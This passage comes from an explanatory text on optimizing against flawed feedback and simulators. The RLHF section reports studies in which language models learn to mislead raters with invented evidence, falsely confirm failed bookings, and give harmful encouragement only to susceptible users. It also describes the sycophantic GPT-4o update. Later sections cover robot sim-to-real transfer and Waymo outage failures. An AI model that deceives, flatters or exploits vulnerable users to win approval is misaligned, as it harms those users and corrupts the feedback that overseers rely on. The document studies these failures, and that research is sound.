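Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. With the first reward model, people's error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The model trained to write code produced programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people thought of. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while an earlier version whose errors people could easily see passed 58.3%.

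Other researchers often cited this result as evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, then examined the training code and found that it had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. In 86 to 88% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the passage. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by making its answers sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

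They then reran the version with general preferences, using whole passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the reasoning therefore accounts for part of the difference. They did not repeat the trial with people or rerun the other two versions. They also found that the program had cut short about a third of the programming problems.

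Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that such cuts are common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long documents. That fairly describes many raters, but the participants in their own trial could consult the passage, while the reward model could not. The trial still shows that the trained models misled people, but it is much weaker evidence that well-run training would produce such models.

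### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Users can also supply the ratings themselves, for example by clicking a thumbs-up button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), because exposing real users to the resulting models would have been unethical and expensive. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model that almost always behaved properly, and repeatedly trained it on its highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

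In one setting, a user asked for a booking, but the tool for making it failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to respond badly to news of an error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions and to leave out the risks of harmful plans. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as it continued. Larger models from a different family, Gemma 2, also learned to behave badly.

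Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. In conversations that resembled therapy, most simulated users rewarded sound advice, while a minority rewarded encouragement for harmful things they wanted to do. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them. A tester who sampled 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of sampling no susceptible users. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, this model scored the same as before training.

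The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

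Williams and colleagues chose which simulated users would reward bad advice, so their experiment cannot show how many real people would. It does show that a model can learn in training to identify such people if they exist, even when they are rare, and that the resulting harm barely changes an average over all users.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. (*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a model to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers.)

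The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

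Before the release, automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' reaction. The user trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it, just as it would on the new reward.

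The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended and had changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the measurements look good.

This case fits the definition of an adversarial failure, because training pushed the model towards behaviour that people approved of but that was bad for some of them. OpenAI published no count of people harmed, and it called its account of the causes an early assessment. Because it changed several things at once, the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It shows that the problem can get through a large company's checks and reach the public.

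### Why the two failures differ

One explanation is that only the second idealization made the reward depend on people's mistakes. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, an unrealistic user changed which conversations the assistant practised, but judges who knew the user's goal gave the score, so the assistant became good at a slightly wrong task. When the reward is a person's approval, a false belief that raises approval increases the reward just as real help does, so training reinforces behaviour that creates such beliefs.

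Several comparisons support this explanation. Wen and colleagues trained other models with the same method but rewarded true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a single model interacted with two kinds of user and behaved badly only towards those whose ratings rewarded bad behaviour. Longer training also made Williams and colleagues' models more harmful, which supports the explanation under the first section's rough test of whether a stronger optimizer does more damage. An attempt to train over longer conversations did not make the models more harmful, apparently because the training was unstable.

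Not every mistake that raters make is worth exploiting. If raters press the wrong button one time in five whatever they see, a right answer wins approval 80% of the time and a wrong one 20%, so the model still does best by being right. The problem arises when the policy can influence the mistakes. Suppose that raters approve 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and that more persuasive writing would raise the second figure to 65%. A model that is right half the time gains 12.5 percentage points of approval by being persuasive, while one that is right 72% of the time gains only 7. The incentive to mislead shrinks, but does not disappear, as the model gets more answers right, which may be part of the reason Chandna and colleagues saw no sign of the problem once the model could find the right answers.

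Separating the reward from the user's approval does not remove all danger. Every assistant in the cross-simulator tests scored higher with the cooperative role-player than with the fitted simulators, so an assistant could in principle raise its score by steering a simulated user into easy conversations. Suh and colleagues warn that an assistant may exploit a simulator's unrealistic replies in this way. They also warn that an assistant trained on language models' scores may learn to exploit the judges' biases, so they used different judges for WildBench. In the speculation game from the section on theorems, the reward was correct and only the transition probabilities were wrong, yet the optimal policy for that model lost most of the available value.

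The two kinds of study also differ in what could go wrong. Suh and colleagues' participants could read the whole draft and knew what they wanted, so they probably approved of roughly what was good for them, and a stiff blog post did them no harm. Williams and colleagues chose situations where users could not see the result or wanted something that was bad for them. The tasks may therefore partly explain why one failure was benign and the other adversarial.

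A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would train two assistants on the same tasks with the same simulated users. Judges who know the hidden goal would reward one assistant, and the simulated users would reward the other based on their own approval. People would then try both, and the experimenters would measure how things turned out for them separately from how much they liked each assistant.

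## Robots and driverless cars outside the simulator

A robot trained in a simulator with unrealistic physics may drop what it is holding or hit the table with its hand, much as an assistant trained with an unrealistic simulated user may write a stiff blog post. Engineers still train robots in simulators because a computer can run thousands of copies at once and simulated failures don't break anything. They then run the finished policy in the physical world, a step roboticists call *sim-to-real transfer*.

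### Friction, delay, sensing and contact

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and the physical environment, from the *performance gap*, the difference between one policy's results in the two. A large reality gap can leave the performance gap small. A simulator without wind is badly wrong about the outdoors, but this costs a factory robot nothing. Their survey lists dozens of sources of error, of which four come up constantly:

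- *Friction* differs between surfaces and changes with wear. A policy that expects the wrong value moves things too far or not far enough.
- *Delay* is often missing from simulated motors, which respond at once. A racing drone at 100 kilometres per hour that reacts after 40 milliseconds has already flown 1.1 metres.
- *Sensing* is too clean. Simulated cameras may lack lens distortion, and simulated noise usually follows a simple normal distribution, while actual noise varies with light, heat and movement.
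- *Contact* is hard to calculate because real objects deform, stick and slip. Simulators replace this with contact at single points or with imaginary springs, which causes most trouble for robot hands.

### Training on many simulators at once

*Domain randomization* deals with these errors without measuring them:

1. The engineer lists the parameters she is unsure of, such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting.
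2. She chooses a range for each.
3. Before every practice run, the program draws a new value for each parameter from its range.
4. The policy trains on all these runs, so it cannot depend on any one value.
5. She then runs the policy on the robot. If the true values lie within her ranges, reality looks to the policy like one more variation.

In an invented example, a robot has to push a block to a line on a floor that is either slippery or rough. A gentle push scores 10 on the slippery floor and 0 on the rough one, a hard push scores 0 on the slippery floor and 10 on the rough one, and a medium push scores 6 on both. A policy trained only on the slippery floor pushes gently and scores 0 if the real floor is rough. A policy trained equally on both floors uses the medium push and scores 6 on either. This training maximizes the average score, so the policy would push gently if 90% of the practice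 floors were slippery. A policy solved for the worst case in an uncertainty set containing both floors would still use the medium push.

A policy with memory can do better, because it can push once, observe how far the block slides and adjust. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) compares the best policy for randomized training with the best policy for the real environment. The first policy's total loss relative to the second grows more slowly than the length of the run, so the average loss per step approaches zero as the run gets longer. This result requires the real environment to be among the simulated ones, which must be finite in number or vary smoothly.

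Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice of parameter ranges in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their program starts with one simulator calibrated to the robot. It repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its range and tests the policy there, then widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. They first tried this on a simpler task, in which a robot hand turns a block to up to 50 requested orientations in a row without dropping it.

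| How the ranges were chosen | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies performed similarly in simulation, but on the robot one did about five times as well as the other. Each policy had only ten trials on the robot, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Randomization mattered even more for vision. Without randomization, the network that estimated the Rubik's cube's orientation from camera images was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. The errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees when randomization was used.

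The best policy then made all 26 quarter turns needed to solve a Rubik's cube from one of the hardest positions in two of ten trials. Ordinary software computed the moves, and sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned. When the hand used cameras alone, it completed none of ten trials.

Akkaya and colleagues also reran a policy from their earlier work on the block. It averaged 4.0 successes on the robot, down from 18.8, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its surroundings. A successful transfer is therefore weak evidence of how well the same policy will do after a repair.

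Randomization still leaves a gap between simulated and real performance on some tasks. In stacking tests reported by *DexSim2Real* (2026), automatic randomization succeeded 85% of the time in simulation and 65% in reality. With the paper's own method, in which a large pretrained model guides the randomization, the success rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

### Correcting the simulator with measurements

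Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this for Swift, a drone that races using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. They trained a policy in simulation, then used it to fly the drone around the real track while external cameras recorded its exact position. They used data from these flights to fit two corrections, one for errors in the simulated forces and one for errors in the drone's estimate of its position. They added both to the simulator and continued training the policy there. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time.

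The corrections apply to one drone on one track. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the system can fail if the track looks different than it did in training, for example under other lighting, whereas human pilots cope with such changes.

By 2026, some policies trained entirely in simulation worked almost as well on real equipment. In *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning* (2026), a robot that moves an ultrasound probe to a requested view succeeded in 390 of 400 real episodes. In *SimRetract* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a robot arm to take over a retractor, the instrument that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. The arm grasped the retractor in 94% of 50 simulated trials and 90% of 50 real trials on a dummy abdomen. In 78% of the real trials, it also kept the tissue in place.

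That result depended on details that hardly mattered in simulation. The robot normally receives an image with everything except the instrument blacked out. Without this mask, the success rate was 88% in simulation and 22% in reality. Replacing the robot's smooth approach with straight segments lowered the rate to 86% in simulation and 54% in reality. A developer who tested only in simulation would have had little reason to keep either feature.

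### Ordinary losses and exploited faults

The 66-point drop without the mask is an ordinary loss of performance. The surgical policy failed because real images contained clutter it had not learned to ignore. It could not have learned to exploit the simulator's faults, because it was trained to imitate scripted demonstrations and never searched for reward. Reinforcement learning does search for reward, and it reinforces any behavior that earns it, including tricks that work only in the simulator.

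Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure of how far simulators overrate the policy optimized in them. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ over all the simulators that the engineer's ranges allow, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ its average over the $n$ simulators drawn for training. The *simulation optimization bias* is

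$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta)$$

The bias is the score that the optimizer reports, averaged over possible draws, minus the best score that any policy could truly have. It is never negative, because the optimizer can fit chance features of a particular draw. This is an example of the optimizer's curse.

In the pushing example with equally likely floors, the medium push has the best true average, 6. An optimizer that trains on one floor always finds a push worth 10 there, so the bias is 4. That push earns an average of 5 across all floors, so the simulator overrates it by 5. With two floors drawn at random the bias is 2, and with ten it is about 0.5.

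An engineer cannot calculate the bias directly because she does not know the best true score. Muratore and colleagues instead compare their policy with others optimized on newly drawn simulators and estimate its shortfall. They keep adding simulators until the upper confidence limit on the shortfall is small enough. They tested the method on a plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole, while policies trained with randomization mostly succeeded.

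The measure assumes that reality is drawn from the same ranges as the simulators. If every simulator has the same fault, the bias can shrink to zero while the policy still exploits that fault.

*Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) reports clear cases of such exploitation. The team started with policies that imitated human demonstrations of eight tasks for a robot hand, then tried to improve the policies by reinforcement learning in simulation.

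| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Further training without constraints | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Further training within the imitation policy's range of actions | 76.2% | 89.9% |

In one task, the unconstrained policy was supposed to push a ball into a goal, but it learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball in a way that only the simulated physics allowed. It succeeded 91% of the time in simulation and 20% in reality. In another task, it twisted a light bulb so hard that it pulled the stand off the table. Each task had only 8 to 24 real trials, but the average success rate across all eight tasks was less than half that of imitation alone.

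This failure also meets the first section's rough test for adversarial failure, which is that a stronger optimizer does more damage. In a cube-grasping task, Yu and colleagues varied the penalty for departing from the human demonstrations. With a weak penalty, the policy did well in simulation but behaved dangerously on the robot. A strong penalty preserved the original policy's mistakes, and a medium one raised success on the real robot from 30% to 60%. Their own method, which lets the optimizer choose freely among actions the imitation policy could already produce and add small corrections, reached 100%. The damage in these tests was to equipment, but the same blow could injure someone.

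A difference between simulated and real scores is poor evidence of exploitation by itself. In the last row of the table, the constrained policy did better in reality because the simulated tests varied conditions more widely. Simulators can also rank policies wrongly. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy trained on real data succeeded 31% of the time in simulation and 40% in reality, while one trained on simulated data succeeded 39% of the time in simulation and 35% in reality. These differences are small, but *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) also reports two training methods that performed similarly in simulation and very differently on the robot.

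*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) suggests a general rule from work on a robotic fish: "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward." In the simulator, a policy with direct control of the tail learned to oscillate it faster than the real motor can. The researchers never ran that policy on the fish, so they do not know how badly it would have swum. Instead, they let the policy adjust only a few features of a fixed swimming motion, so the simulated physics had to be right only for the motions those adjustments could produce.

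Making the simulator predict better does not reliably solve the problem. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. Singh briefly trained 18 copies of the network on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 produced policies that failed. Singh tested the policies in a separate physics program, not on a robot.

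Prediction tests usually score a simulator on recorded motion, but a policy in training may reach states that the recordings don't cover. The ten recorded walks that Singh started from contain no falls, so they cannot test a simulator's predictions for a toppling robot. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* therefore treats simulator training as a zero-sum game. One player looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its true value, and the other revises the simulator to reduce that error.

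### When a robot finds no way through

Swift's policy had no information about its opponent, and four of its ten defeats came from collisions with the other drone. On a pavement or a road, a robot constantly has to predict what people will do. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators usually represent people as simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions.

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*. If a robot predicts people's paths without accounting for the fact that they will make room, every route through a dense crowd appears to end in a collision, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

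One cause is uncertainty. The further ahead the robot predicts, the wider the area where each person might be, until these areas cover the whole corridor. But Trautman and Krause argued that even perfect predictions of each person's own path would not be enough. Suppose four people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast down a corridor three metres wide. They leave one metre free, split into five gaps of 20 centimetres, so a robot 60 centimetres wide can't fit through any of them. If the people moved sideways, as they would for another pedestrian, the robot would pass with 40 centimetres to spare.

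Their remedy was to predict the paths of the robot and the people together, giving more probability to combinations in which they all avoid one another. Trautman and other colleagues tested this in 2013 with 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner, so the false assumption that people never make room had caused danger as well as delay.

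### Planning on being let in

A planner can also expect too much cooperation. In 2016, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues designed a driverless car that takes into account how its own movements change what a human driver does. Let $u_R$ be the car's planned actions over the next moments and $u_H$ the driver's. The model assumes that the driver sees the plan and responds in the best way for her own reward $R_H$, which the researchers estimated from recorded driving. The car then maximizes its reward $R_R$ given that response:

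$$\max_{u_R} R_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(u_R, u_H)$$

A car that treats others as moving obstacles waits for a large gap before merging, but a car that plans with a model of the other driver merges in front of her because the model predicts that she will brake. At a crossing, the second car learned to reverse slightly so that the other driver would go first. People in a driving simulator mostly reacted as the model predicted, so the approach can work with attentive drivers.

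The danger is in treating the other driver's response as certain, as in the A/B game from the section on theorems. If waiting is worth 0, a successful merge 5 and a crash −1,000, cutting in is the wrong choice when the other driver fails to brake more than one time in 201. A planner that assumes a best response cuts in anyway. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit false assumptions about simulated people. If the simulated driver always brakes in time, a stronger optimizer would find ever smaller gaps to cut into, which would make the failure adversarial.

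Sadigh and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in a second paper that year. The car first edges towards the other lane to test whether the driver there reacts. If she does not, the car holds back because she may be distracted.

Jaime Fernández Fisac, Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues generalized this caution in 2018. Their robot predicts people with the Boltzmann model but keeps a probability for each value of $\beta$, which here measures how far it can trust the model. Suppose it expects a pedestrian to stay on the pavement, which it thinks is worth 1 to her, and not to step towards the road, worth −1. It is 95% sure that $\beta = 3$, which makes such a step very unlikely (0.25%), and gives 5% to $\beta = 0$, which makes it a coin toss. If she steps towards the road, Bayes' rule lowers its belief in $\beta = 3$ to

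$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0025}{0.95 \times 0.0025 + 0.05 \times 0.5} = 0.09$$

The robot's probability that her next step will also be towards the road rises from 3% to 46%, so it keeps well away from her. A robot with $\beta$ fixed at 3 would still estimate it at 0.25%. The first robot can respond without knowing why she left the pavement, which helps when she is avoiding a puddle that it cannot see.

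In crowds, this caution brings back the freezing robot problem, because a robot with less confidence in its model predicts that each person might go almost anywhere. The method is safe only where the robot can safely slow down or stop.

### Driverless cars at dark traffic lights

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, where Alphabet's Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that many of Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, some mid-ride. Some failed to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025). Tow-truck operators spent hours removing cars. Waymo suspended the service that evening and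 resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

In a statement quoted by Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally request a "confirmation check" first. It said the cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day but did not say how many times they had failed, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. Waymo explained that the requests had spiked suddenly and that a backlog had delayed some of the answers. It promised to update the software.

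In the off-switch game, a robot should ask a person when in doubt. This is sensible for a single car, but it can overwhelm staff when all the cars are in doubt at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff can answer 20 requests a minute and that 1,000 cars each ask once every two hours, or about 8 requests a minute in total. If a power cut makes each moving car ask every 20 minutes, requests at first arrive at 50 a minute. Cars stand still while they wait for an answer, so the queue grows until about 600 have stopped. The remaining 400 then make about 20 requests a minute, which staff can handle.

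Stopping also puts other people at risk. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake or during a fire. A passenger can get out of a stopped car, but a driver stuck behind an empty one cannot correct what it does. Those drivers were worse off than they would have been on the same street without driverless cars, so for them this was undirected harm. Nothing in the reports suggests that the cars' optimization favoured blocking the road.

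The public accounts do not show which assumption failed in each car. Waymo cited the number of requests, but the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, which Axios linked to the risk of cars losing contact with remote staff. Some cars may also have waited for human drivers to take turns at junctions where nobody was taking turns. All three failures look the same on video, as a stationary car with flashing lights.

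Waymo gave a more informative account of an earlier failure. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle across two lanes. When Waymo recalled the software two months later, it explained that the cars had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Such explanations usually follow a crash. The US federal reporting order in force during the San Francisco power cut covered crashes, so it did not require companies to report a car that blocked a junction without one.
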